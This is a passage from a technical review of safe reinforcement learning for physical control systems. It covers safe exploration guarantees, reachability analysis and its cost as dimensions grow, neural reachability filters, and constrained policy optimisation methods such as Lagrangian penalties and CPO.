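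The analysis allows random disturbances at every step, up to a known maximum size $\bar\eta$. The agent maintains the set $\mathcal{F}_n$ of all models that fall within its error bars, and it uses only pessimistically safe policies. Such a policy keeps the system within its limits and returns it to the safe set under every model in $\mathcal{F}_n$ and every possible disturbance. The real dynamics belong to $\mathcal{F}_n$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, so these policies are safe for the real system with at least that probability.

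This setup restores recursive feasibility. $\mathcal{F}_n$ contains only models that agree with all the error bars since the start. New data can only remove models from it, so a plan that was safe for all the old models is safe for all the remaining ones. The safe set may grow but not shrink, and it must be invariant under a backup policy, with a margin, for every model in $\mathcal{F}_n$. Prajapat and colleagues can therefore use the standard argument of shifting the old plan and appending the backup policy.

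To learn, the agent has to collect data where the model is uncertain, but it can't reliably steer to a particular state without knowing the dynamics. It therefore combines pessimism about safety with optimism about exploration. It picks a pessimistically safe policy that, under at least one model in $\mathcal{F}_n$, passes through an input where the error bars are at least $\epsilon_d$ wide. If the real system stays close to this predicted path, the agent gets a measurement from a place it knew little about. If the system strays, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent gets data from there. In both cases, it obtains at least one measurement at an input where the error bars were at least $\epsilon_c$ wide, where $\epsilon_c < \epsilon_d$.

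That this process ends follows from a counting argument. Every round of exploration yields a minimum amount of information about the dynamics. For common kernels, though, the total amount of information that can be had, $\gamma_n$, grows so slowly with the number of measurements that the rounds must at some point run out. The maximum number of rounds $n^*$ is the largest integer that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\,\gamma_{n^*}} \le \frac{C}{\epsilon_c^2},$$

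where $C$ depends on the length of the plans and on the noise. At a threshold half as large, the right-hand side is four times as large, so precise models can take much longer to learn.

When exploration ends, the agent can verify every policy that is safe for the real system with a margin $\epsilon$ and is connected by a continuous path of safe policies to those it could verify at the start. It may miss safe policies that lack such a path, as may any method that runs only safe policies. For instance, if a robot could safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but every route in between hit the obstacle, an agent that knew only the left-hand routes might never discover the right-hand ones.

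An agent with a particular task doesn't need to learn the dynamics everywhere, so Prajapat and colleagues add an algorithm, SageDynX, that explores only as much as the task requires. It computes an upper estimate of the achievable reward, using the most favourable model in $\mathcal{F}_n$, and a lower estimate that holds for every model in the set. The algorithm stops when the two estimates are close enough that further exploration could not improve the result by much. Until then, the agent replans after each informative measurement, always keeping a safe way back that it seldom has to take.

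The second theorem concerns the policy $\hat\pi$ that SageDynX returns. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the run is safe throughout, it ends after at most $n^*$ rounds, and

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - K\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps $H$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy in a restricted class. The policies in this class keep a distance $\epsilon$ from all limits, end in the safe set after $H$ steps, and have a continuous connection to the policies that the agent can already verify. They may start anywhere in the safe set. The result is thus close to optimal among cautious, short-range policies. A cart that could reach its goal sooner by going so fast that it needed more than $H$ steps to return to safety would fall outside the comparison. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on performance covers only a finite horizon, whereas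 the safety guarantee has no time limit.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ must be at least a certain multiple of the largest disturbance, and that multiple can grow exponentially with the length of the plans, because the proof has to allow for the worst way a small error could grow from step to step. With the paper's equations for a pendulum experiment, an error can grow by up to 15% per step in the paper's norm, or by a factor of about 70 over a plan of 31 steps. For systems whose controller makes errors shrink, the multiple depends much less on plan length. The theorem also assumes that the agent can steer between any two states of the safe set within a fixed time and already knows the dynamics inside the set to within $\epsilon_c$.

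Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on the pendulum, a racing car with a four-dimensional state and a drone with a six-dimensional state. They compared it with a controller that learned nothing during the run and, for the car and drone, also with one that explored for a fixed period before starting the task. In the car and drone tests, SageDynX's total deviation from the path of a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of the other two controllers' deviation. Computing a sequence of actions for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

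To make the planning problem tractable, Prajapat and colleagues drew a limited number of models from the GP, 50 for the pendulum, and looked for a sequence of actions that was safe under all of them. A finite sample can miss the worst case, so the theory requires somewhat tighter limits. They skipped the tightening and instead adjusted the number of samples until the limits held. They also planned fixed sequences of actions without feedback rules. As with SafeMPC, the controller in the experiments was therefore an approximation of the one in the proof.

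## What the proof assumes, and what it costs as the number of dimensions grows

SafeMPC's theorem assumes that the designers can provide five things: a safe region with a controller for it, error bars that contain the true dynamics, limits on how fast those dynamics can change, an exact measurement of the state, and a solver that delivers plans in time. In their experiments, Koller and colleagues met some of these conditions only approximately, and met others by using information that a real learner would lack.

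### A safe place to start

The base case of the induction requires a terminal set and a backup policy. Without them, the agent has no safe plan to store before it has learned anything, and its later plans have no safe set to end in. If the agent had to find the backup policy itself, it would be exploring without a safety guarantee.

Some earlier methods assume a backup policy that is safe everywhere. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) argue that it is unclear how to find one. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, their paper, assumes only a policy that stabilises the system in some small region. A designer can often derive such a policy from a rough model, since most models are accurate near the operating point and less accurate further away.

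SafeMPC also needs only a local controller. For the pendulum, both that controller and the terminal set came from the true system. The set was a polytope inside the controller's true region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller brings the pendulum back upright. Designers who had only the prior model, with its wrong mass and missing friction, would have had to choose a smaller set to be sure it lay inside that region, and the experiments do not show how much smaller.

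Koller and colleagues also restrict the method to deterministic systems, because a suitable controller and region are hard to design when transitions are random. If every step adds normally distributed noise and the motor's force is limited, the system will eventually leave any bounded region.

### Error bars that contain the truth

If the true value lies outside an error bar, the real system can end up outside the plan's ellipsoids. The controller may detect this from its next measurement, but by then the stored plan no longer protects the system.

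No statistical model can give reliable error bars for arbitrary functions, as Koller and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore needs $B_g$, the bound on the complexity of the unknown part $g$. Finitely many observations cannot confirm this bound, because $g$ could always have a spike between them. If the designers choose $B_g$ too small, the stated probability of safety no longer holds, but if they choose it too large, the error bars may become too wide for any plan to pass the checks.

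The experiments avoided this choice by fixing $\beta$ at 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who also fixed it at 2, say this gives a high-probability condition for each state separately, not for all states jointly. A two-step plan for the cart-pole involves eight error bars, one for each of four variables at each step. If each held independently with 95.4% probability, all eight would hold with 69% probability.

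The theoretical factor can be much larger. With noise of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$, it is $B_g + 1.6$ if the information capacity $\gamma_n$ is 10, and $B_g + 4.1$ if $\gamma_n$ is 100. In the cart-pole experiment, the agent updated its model only after each episode of 50 steps, so strictly the factor has to cover all the predictions of an episode.

Koller and colleagues also limited the GP to 150 observations. An exact GP has to invert a matrix with one row per observation, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. The cart-pole agent makes 400 observations, so the limit makes this step about 19 times faster. When there were more than 150, the program selected the most informative ones, those with the largest predictive variance. Using fewer observations widens the error bars, which reduces performance. It is less clear whether the error bars remain calibrated,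 because the formula for $\beta$ applies to a model that uses every observation so far, not to a subset selected in hindsight.

### Smoothness, measurement and computing time

The ellipsoids are guaranteed to contain the true state only if the assumed Lipschitz constants are not too low. In the one-variable example from the previous section, the designers assumed $g$ had a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, and without feedback the half-width after five steps was 0.45. If the true constant is 0.3, the real state can be up to 0.66 from the centre, outside the interval the controller checked. A constant that is too high is safe but makes the ellipsoids larger than necessary.

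Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, when a robot's foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that even a slight change of policy can drastically change the behaviour of a discontinuous system, so data from one state are of little use for predicting what happens in neighbouring states.

Even with the right constants, the program has to compute each ellipsoid's largest radius, which is an eigenvalue problem. Koller and colleagues stop the iterative calculation after $p^2$ rounds, where $p$ is the state dimension, and report that this seems accurate enough. Stopping too early could make the radius too small, which would also make the margin too small.

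If the controller knows its state only to within some error, the chain of ellipsoids has to start wider. In the one-variable example, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 adds 0.37 to the half-width after five steps without feedback. A robot that relies on a camera doesn't measure its state directly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* identifies high-dimensional and partially observable settings as the main barrier to scaling the methods it covers.

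A slow solver is less dangerous than the other failures. In SafeMPC, the controller can treat a missed deadline like a failed search and follow the stored plan, so slowness reduces performance but not safety. Koller and colleagues expect a carefully optimised version could run in real time, but they give no measured times. In the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the heavy computation doesn't have to run in real time, because any policy that has passed the check remains safe within its region. The machine can keep using that policy while the program computes a better one.

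### The argument from dimension

All of these conditions can be met for a pendulum, at least in principle. A well-known argument purports to show that large systems are out of reach:

1. Permanent safety requires staying in a control-invariant set.
2. Computing the largest such set takes time exponential in the state dimension.
3. Therefore large systems cannot have safety guarantees.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of a control-invariant set. If a controller keeps a deterministic system within its limits forever, the states the system passes through form such a set, because in each of them some allowed action leads to the next.

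The second premise comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard way to compute the largest set. The method starts from the forbidden states and works backwards to find every state from which the system can no longer be guaranteed to avoid them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial on the method.

Let $g(s)$ now be a safety margin, such as the distance to the end of the rail, which is positive in allowed states and zero or negative in forbidden ones. The controller chooses actions $a$ to keep the margin large, while a disturbance $w$, such as wind, pushes the other way. The disturbance may respond instantly to every action, which makes the analysis cover the worst case. The value function

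$$V(\tau, s) = \max_{a(\cdot)}\ \min_{w(\cdot)}\ \min_{0 \le t \le \tau} g(s_t)$$

gives the smallest margin that will occur in the next $\tau$ seconds if the system starts in $s$ and both sides play as well as possible. States with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube. From these states, the worst disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does. The tube grows with $\tau$, and the states that it never reaches form the largest control-invariant set.

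For a system that moves according to $\dot s = f(s,a,w)$, the value function solves

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - H,\ V - g\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(0,s) = g(s),$$

$$H = \max_a \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,w).$$

The term $V - g$ ensures that the smallest future margin never exceeds the present one. The other term describes how the value changes as the controller and the disturbance move the system.

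The cart is simple enough to solve by hand. Its position is $x$, its velocity is $v$, it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the rail ends at 3. Without disturbances and with enough time to stop, the solution for a cart moving right is

$$V = 3 - x - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

The derivatives of $V$ are $-1$ with respect to position and $-v/5$ with respect to velocity. Full braking maximizes $H$, giving $-v + (v/5)\cdot 5 = 0$, so $V$ no longer changes as $\tau$ grows. Setting $V = 0$ gives the braking limit from the previous section, $x + v^2/10 = 3$. The calculation yields both the largest safe set and a controller that keeps the cart in it.

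Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to solve the equation on a grid that covers all combinations of the state variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid cells | Memory at 8 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^4$ | 80 kilobytes |
| 4 | $10^8$ | 0.8 gigabytes |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 8 terabytes |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 800 million terabytes |

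A thousandfold increase in computing power allows only one and a half more variables. A coarser grid reduces the computation, but ten points along the cart's 13-metre rail would be 1.4 metres apart, too far to represent a target 0.4 metres from the end.

Published estimates of the practical limit are close, at about four or five dimensions. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, call problems with about five dimensions intractable. According to Alla, Dower and Liu (2022), in *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis*, grid methods on standard computers typically handle no more than four state variables. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the limit at five.

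These limits apply to grids and do not show that every method takes exponential time for every system, which the argument would require.

### Checking a learned model cell by cell

The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues has a similar problem, although it doesn't solve a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It uses a Lyapunov function $v(s)$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the height of the ground above the bottom of a valley. If every step under policy $\pi$ lowers $v$ throughout the region where $v(s) \le c$, the system stays in that region and eventually reaches the goal.

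The agent does not know exactly where the next step will lead, so it computes an upper bound $u_n(s)$ on the next value of $v$ from the GP's error bars. It can't test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid and demands a margin:

$$u_n(s) < v(s) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, where distance is the sum of the differences in all variables. $L_v$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. The margin accounts for any change between grid points. If the test succeeds at every grid point in the region, the whole region is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

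Suppose $L_v = 1$, $L_f = 1.2$ and $L_\pi = 1$, which gives $L_{\Delta v} = 3.4$. With $\tau = 0.01$, each step must lower $v$ by more than 0.034. If each variable has a range of 2, a regular grid this fine has 40,000 points for two variables, 26 billion for four and $10^{30}$ for ten. The distance between two points is the sum of their differences in each variable, so the grid spacing must shrink as variables are added, and the count grows faster than in the table above.

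The test can never succeed very close to the goal, because $v$ is already below 0.034 there and can't become negative. The theory avoids this problem by accepting the initial safe set without the test.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that the agent will explore as much as an idealised explorer could under the same safety restrictions. Their bound on the number of measurements includes the number of grid state-action pairs this explorer could reach, so it can also grow exponentially with dimension. The later bound by Prajapat and colleagues does not include such a count.

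Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version, which kept the safety check but not the exploration guarantee, on a simulated pendulum with two state variables. After 50 observations, the agent had improved a neural-network policy and enlarged its safe region without letting the pendulum fall. They acknowledge that the grid suffers from the curse of dimensionality, and suggest making it fine only where necessary.

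### Doing without the largest set

The computation needed to find the largest control-invariant set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This does not prove that guaranteeing permanent safety is equally hard, because permanent safety requires only some control-invariant set, which need not be the largest.

MPC makes use of this gap, since its proof holds even when the terminal set is small. Not counting its centre, an ellipsoidal set around an operating point takes 10 numbers to describe for four state variables and 55 for ten. For a linear system, standard matrix calculations find such a set in polynomial time. For a nonlinear system, the designers also have to bound the error of the linear approximation.

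Ellipsoidal safe sets restrict how the system can move. An ellipsoid that touches every side of a box fills 31% of it in four dimensions but 0.25% in ten. Volume is a crude measure of this restriction because most machines use a small part of their state space, but a system with more variables has more ways to leave a small set.

SafeMPC shows another form that the cost can take. Its calculations for each step of a plan are matrix operations, which remain manageable with ten variables. But the factor of $\sqrt p$ by which the method stretches its margins makes the ellipsoids grow with the dimension. Take $p$ independent copies of the one-variable example with feedback and treat them as a single system. If the ellipsoid is a ball of radius $r$, the next radius is

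$$r_{k+1} = 0.5\,r_k + \sqrt{p}\,(0.12\,r_k + 0.05).$$

The radius levels off at 0.13 for one variable, 0.38 for four and 1.3 for ten, but grows without limit for twenty. The copies do not affect one another, so the growth comes entirely from the enclosure method. A controller with such ellipsoids would soon find no admissible plan and would have to rely on its backup policy.

### Structure that shrinks the problem

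If the controller treated the copies separately, each would keep its half-width of 0.13. Many real systems can be split up in a similar way. This weakens the second premise, because the exponential growth with dimension applies to a general nonlinear system but often not to the particular system being controlled.

Chen and Tomlin show that the exact solution for a system of decoupled parts can be built from the solutions for the parts. Bansal and colleagues describe a later technique that also works when the parts share some states, actions or disturbances. It gave exact reachable sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. If ten variables split into groups of four, four and two, with 100 grid points per variable, the three grids have about $2 \times 10^8$ cells in total, compared with $10^{20}$ for a single grid over all ten.

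When a system does not split cleanly, designers can separate two parts by treating the variable that links them as a disturbance. The safety guarantee still holds, but the result is more cautious. For linear systems, a method based on the Hopf formula finds the value function at a single state by optimisation, so it needs no grid.

Sometimes the number of variables depends on how the designers describe the problem. Two aircraft, each with a two-dimensional position and a heading, have six variables. But whether they collide depends only on the position and heading of one relative to the other, which leaves three. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson et al., 2026) uses this to check a six-dimensional calculation against a three-dimensional solution on a grid of $81^3$ points, or about 530,000. A six-dimensional grid of the same fineness would have 280 billion.

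A safety analysis based on a simplified model can also protect a complicated machine. Bansal and colleagues describe an experiment in which a quadrotor was trained by reinforcement learning without crashing, while an analysis based on a point-mass model limited its actions. The guarantee depends on whether the disturbances allowed for in the analysis cover everything the simplified model leaves out.

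Linear MPC can handle many more dimensions, as in the industrial problem with 256 state variables and 32 inputs. With linear dynamics, linear limits and a quadratic objective, the planning problem is convex, and the work per iteration of a suitable solver grows with the cube of the combined number of state variables and inputs. Here, each iteration takes roughly 24 million operations per step of the plan, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

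But solving the planning problem quickly establishes permanent safety only if the controller also has a terminal set and margins that cover the model's errors, which practical controllers often omit. The industrial example therefore weakens the conclusion less than its size suggests.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a proof for large systems. Its method computes certified outer bounds on the states a system can reach under bounded uncertainty, and uses these bounds in online planning. It also applies to systems whose dynamics or controllers are neural networks. The experiments include robot hardware and systems with up to 72 dimensions.

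These are forward reachable sets, like SafeMPC's ellipsoids. They contain the states a given plan can lead to, and computing them is much easier than finding every state from which some controller could keep the system safe. A forward set guarantees safety only for the length of the plan, so the plan still has to end in a control-invariant set.

### Neural networks in place of grids

When a system has no convenient structure, a neural network can approximate the value function. In 2017, Bansal and colleagues could report such results only for systems with two and three variables. DeepReach, a method from 2021, made larger problems practical. It trains a network on randomly sampled states and times to reduce the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Givens and colleagues used networks with three layers of 512 neurons, which have fewer than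 about a million parameters. By comparison, a grid with 100 points per variable would need $10^{26}$ cells for their largest system.

Later versions improved the training. ExactBC builds the condition $V(0,s) = g(s)$ into the network's output, so the network no longer has to learn it. MADR (2025) also simulates the system with a planning controller and trains the network on the resulting margins. But these methods penalise overestimates and underestimates equally, so the network may well classify an unsafe state as safe.

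ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, is designed to err on the safe side. It represents the value as

$$V_\theta(\tau,s) = g(s) - \tau\,\mathrm{softplus}\big(\mathrm{NN}_\theta(\tau,s)\big),$$

where softplus is a function that is always positive. The learned value therefore never exceeds the present margin. Training also pushes the quantity $\partial V_\theta/\partial\tau - H$ below $-\epsilon$, which leaves room for errors smaller than $\epsilon$. A further term in the loss prevents the network from simply classifying every state as unsafe.

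If the network solved this modified equation perfectly, its values would lie below the true ones by at most $\epsilon\tau$, and it would miss no unsafe state. A trained network never solves it perfectly, but Givens and colleagues prove that a filter can still cover every truly unsafe state if the residual exceeds zero by at most $\delta_r$ everywhere. The filter does this by treating all states with $V_\theta \le \delta_r T$ as unsafe, where $T$ is the time horizon.

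It is difficult to show that the bound holds everywhere. They sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time and chose the bound so that, with 99.9% confidence, it holds for 99% of the sampling distribution. They say this is not a formal certificate. The remaining 1% could include the states that matter most, and the bound covers a horizon of only one time unit.

In simulation, they used each learned value function to override a simple controller whenever $V_\theta \le 0$. The table shows how often the vehicles collided:

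| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, safe starts | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, safe starts | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables, unverified starts | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables, unverified starts | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

The first two rows use the same game, with a learned adversary as the pursuing aircraft. All starting states are known to be safe, so a perfect filter would prevent every collision. Yet ConDR's collision rate rose from 0.4% to 7.8% when the network had to work with six variables. For the last two rows, no exact solution exists to show which starting states were safe, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

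In the six-variable problem, ConDR's value was at or below the true value in 99.4% of sampled states, so a collision rate of 7.8% seems surprisingly high. One likely reason is that the filter intervenes only at the edge of the set it considers unsafe, where small errors in the value or its slope matter most. A bound that holds in 99% of randomly chosen states is weak evidence that the value and slope are accurate there.

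Neural reachability weakens the second premise by replacing exact computation with approximation, but it also replaces proof with statistical evidence. Turning that evidence into a proof would require bounding the residual at every state. If only Lipschitz constants are available, this again requires a grid, so checking the set takes computation exponential in the number of dimensions, as computing it exactly did.

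### The price of learning the dynamics

The argument from dimension also leaves out the data needed to learn the dynamics, which matters especially for safe exploration. Decomposition, linear MPC and DeepReach all start from a model of the dynamics, and ConDR tolerates only a limited error in it. An exploring agent has to learn at least part of the dynamics from data, with error bars narrow enough for its plans to pass the checks.

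An observation helps less when there are more inputs, because the differences in each input add up to a larger distance. For a dynamics model, the inputs are the state variables and the actions. Take the GP from the previous section, with kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$ and noise of 0.1, and a single observation that differs from the point of interest by 0.5 in every input. With one input, the observation reduces the standard deviation at that point from 1 to 0.48. With the cart-pole's five inputs, the standard deviation only falls to 0.85, and with thirteen, as for a quadrotor with ten state variables and three actions, it only falls to 0.98.

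Several nearby observations help more than one, but the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input has a range of 4 and every point needs an observation within 0.5 of it in each input, covering the space takes 64 observations for the pendulum's three inputs, 1,024 for the cart-pole's five and 67 million for the quadrotor's thirteen, compared with SafeMPC's limit of 150.

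The factor $\beta$ grows too, because it contains the information capacity $\gamma_n$. When observations are far apart, they are almost unrelated, and $\gamma_n$ increases nearly in proportion to their number. For 150 such observations of a single output, with $\delta = 0.01$, the theoretical factor approaches $B_g + 7.5$. In the long run $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly, but its standard bound for this kernel is of order $(\ln n)^{m+1}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. Prajapat and colleagues use this slowdown to prove that exploration ends, so their limit on the number of rounds can be very large in high dimensions.

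An agent that learns only what its task requires, as with SageDynX, needs fewer measurements. Prior knowledge can reduce the number much further. With a linear kernel, for example, the bound on $\gamma_n$ grows only in proportion to $m \ln n$. If the designers of a quadrotor know its equations except for the mass and a drag coefficient, the agent has to estimate only those two numbers, however many state variables there are. If they do not know how the air flows near a wall, the agent has to learn a function of position, velocity and tilt together, and it again needs many measurements to narrow the error bars.

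## How model-free reinforcement learning handles constraints, and why they stay soft

Computing safe sets and learning the dynamics precisely both take far more computation or data as state variables are added. Model-free reinforcement learning does neither, so it can handle systems with far more state variables than those in the proofs described so far.

### Why model-free methods scale

The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The algorithm runs this policy for a batch of episodes and estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the expected reward fastest:

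$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of sampling an action from its policy. A gradient step makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The formula contains neither the dynamics nor any set of safe states. The machine or simulator supplies the next state, and a batch average approximates the expectation.

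Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with 9, 32 and 102 state variables this way in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. All their policy networks had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. Counting weights and biases, the network has about 2,800 parameters for the smallest robot and 9,000 for the largest. A grid with 100 points per variable would grow from $10^{18}$ cells to $10^{204}$ for the same robots.

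These methods need a lot of data. The 32-variable robot, a four-legged "ant", took 100,000 steps per update, and in one training run it needed about 350 updates, or 35 million steps, to learn to run. The cart-pole agent of Koller and colleagues learned from 400 steps. A real robot that acts 50 times a second would have to explore nonstop for about eight days to take 35 million steps.

### A fixed penalty

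The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. The agent then maximises $J(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, with a constant $\lambda$ that the designers choose.

Achiam and colleagues found the outcome very sensitive to the size of the penalty. In their Circle task, a robot earns reward for running along a wide circle but has to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the ant-shaped robot collected the reward but violated the constraint heavily. With a penalty of 5, it stayed in the strip but never learned to earn any reward.

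Sometimes no penalty produces the intended behaviour. In the two-action example from the first section, going left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left forever if the penalty is below 1 and goes right at once if it is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, so no penalty singles out the policy that is best under an average budget of 5.

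Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers cannot tell before training which fixed penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. They add that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not make the agent safe while it is learning.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method searches for the right penalty during training. It uses the function

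$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and looks for the policy that maximises it and the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimises it. After each batch, the algorithm first updates the multiplier,

$$\lambda_k = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_{k-1} + K_I\,(\hat J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big\},$$

and then takes a policy-gradient step with the new value. Here $\hat J_c$ is the average cost in the batch and $K_I$ is a learning rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when it is under.

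As an invented example, suppose the budget is 25, $K_I = 0.02$, and each policy update changes the expected cost by $10\,(1-\lambda)$. Pursuing reward alone then raises the cost by 10 per update, while a multiplier of 1 keeps the cost constant. The agent starts with a cautious policy and a multiplier of zero.

| Update | Expected cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.20 |
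| 4 | 43 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 47.4 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 42.8 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 7.5 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 25.6 | 0.01 |

At update 2, the cost has reached the budget but not exceeded it, so the multiplier is still zero. When the multiplier passes 1, the cost is almost twice the budget. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is too high, so it overshoots, and the agent becomes far more cautious than it needs to be. The cycle repeats about every 14 updates, and at least six policies in each cycle are over budget. The swings in this example never die out, but in a real problem riskier behaviour usually brings diminishing returns, which damp them.

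Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed oscillations or slowly settling overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They attribute this to the update rule, which is a form of integral control, meaning that the correction depends on the accumulated past error. The multiplier therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, as in the table.

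A larger $K_I$ makes the multiplier react faster. In the experiments, this shortened and weakened the oscillations, but beyond a certain point the agent earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Proofs that the method converges to a policy within the budget have also relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

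Their remedy adds two terms to the rule. With $\Delta_k = \hat J_c(\pi_k) - d$ and $I_k = \max\{0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k\}$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\big\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max\{0,\ \hat J_c(\pi_k) - \hat J_c(\pi_{k-1})\}\big\}.$$

The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, responds to the current excess. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, responds to a rise in cost even when the agent is still within budget. In the invented example, $K_P = 0.05$ lowers the peak from 47.4 to 38, and the cost then settles close to the budget. Adding $K_D = 0.05$ raises the multiplier to 0.5 at update 2, before the cost exceeds the budget.

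In the robot tasks, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and gave higher rewards for the same total excess cost. The derivative term removed overshoot in a task using Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints.

Neither term removes the need for violations, though. Once the cost has settled at the budget, both terms are zero and the integral term must supply the whole multiplier. In the example the multiplier has to be 1, so $I_k$ must reach $1/0.02 = 50$. Since $I_k$ starts at zero, it reaches 50 only if the total amount by which costs exceed the budget is 50 more than the total amount by which they fall below it.

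Designers could avoid this by starting with a high multiplier. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 with their smallest robot, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. They doubt that this works in general, because once the multiplier has come down, the agent may learn a new behaviour that needs a higher one again. Their ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, and then its costs spiked.

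The right multiplier also depends on the units of the reward. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the multiplier must be 10 times as large, and it takes longer to reach that value with unchanged settings. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. In their tests, the learning curves then stayed nearly identical when they scaled the rewards up or down by a factor of 10.

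### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, has no slowly changing multiplier. Before each update, the algorithm predicts how candidate policies would change the expected cost, and picks the best one that it predicts will stay within the budget:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]$$

subject to

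$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the expected extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of an action chosen by the old policy. Both expectations use states that the old policy visited and actions that the new one would take there. The last condition limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to a step size $\delta$. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

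In the invented example, the cost reaches 25 at update 2. CPO would then allow only changes it predicts will not raise the cost, which amounts to raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 in a single update. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.

The prediction is reliable only near the old policy, because a different policy visits different states. If a new policy drives the cart a little faster, the cart may reach a part of the rail that it never reached before, and the old data contain no costs from there. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

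$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the actions the new policy would choose in a given state. A value of 0.1 is not extreme, because it only takes one state where those actions raise the chance of ten additional unsafe steps by one percentage point.

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon_c = 0.1$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound gives:

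| Discount $\gamma$ | Excess over the budget that the bound permits | Highest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 |

At a discount of 0.99, the guarantee rules out no policy, because it permits an excess of 140 and no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 and a step size of 0.01, for which the bound is even looser. At a discount of 0.9, the bound does restrict the policy, but costs more than a few dozen steps ahead have almost no weight.

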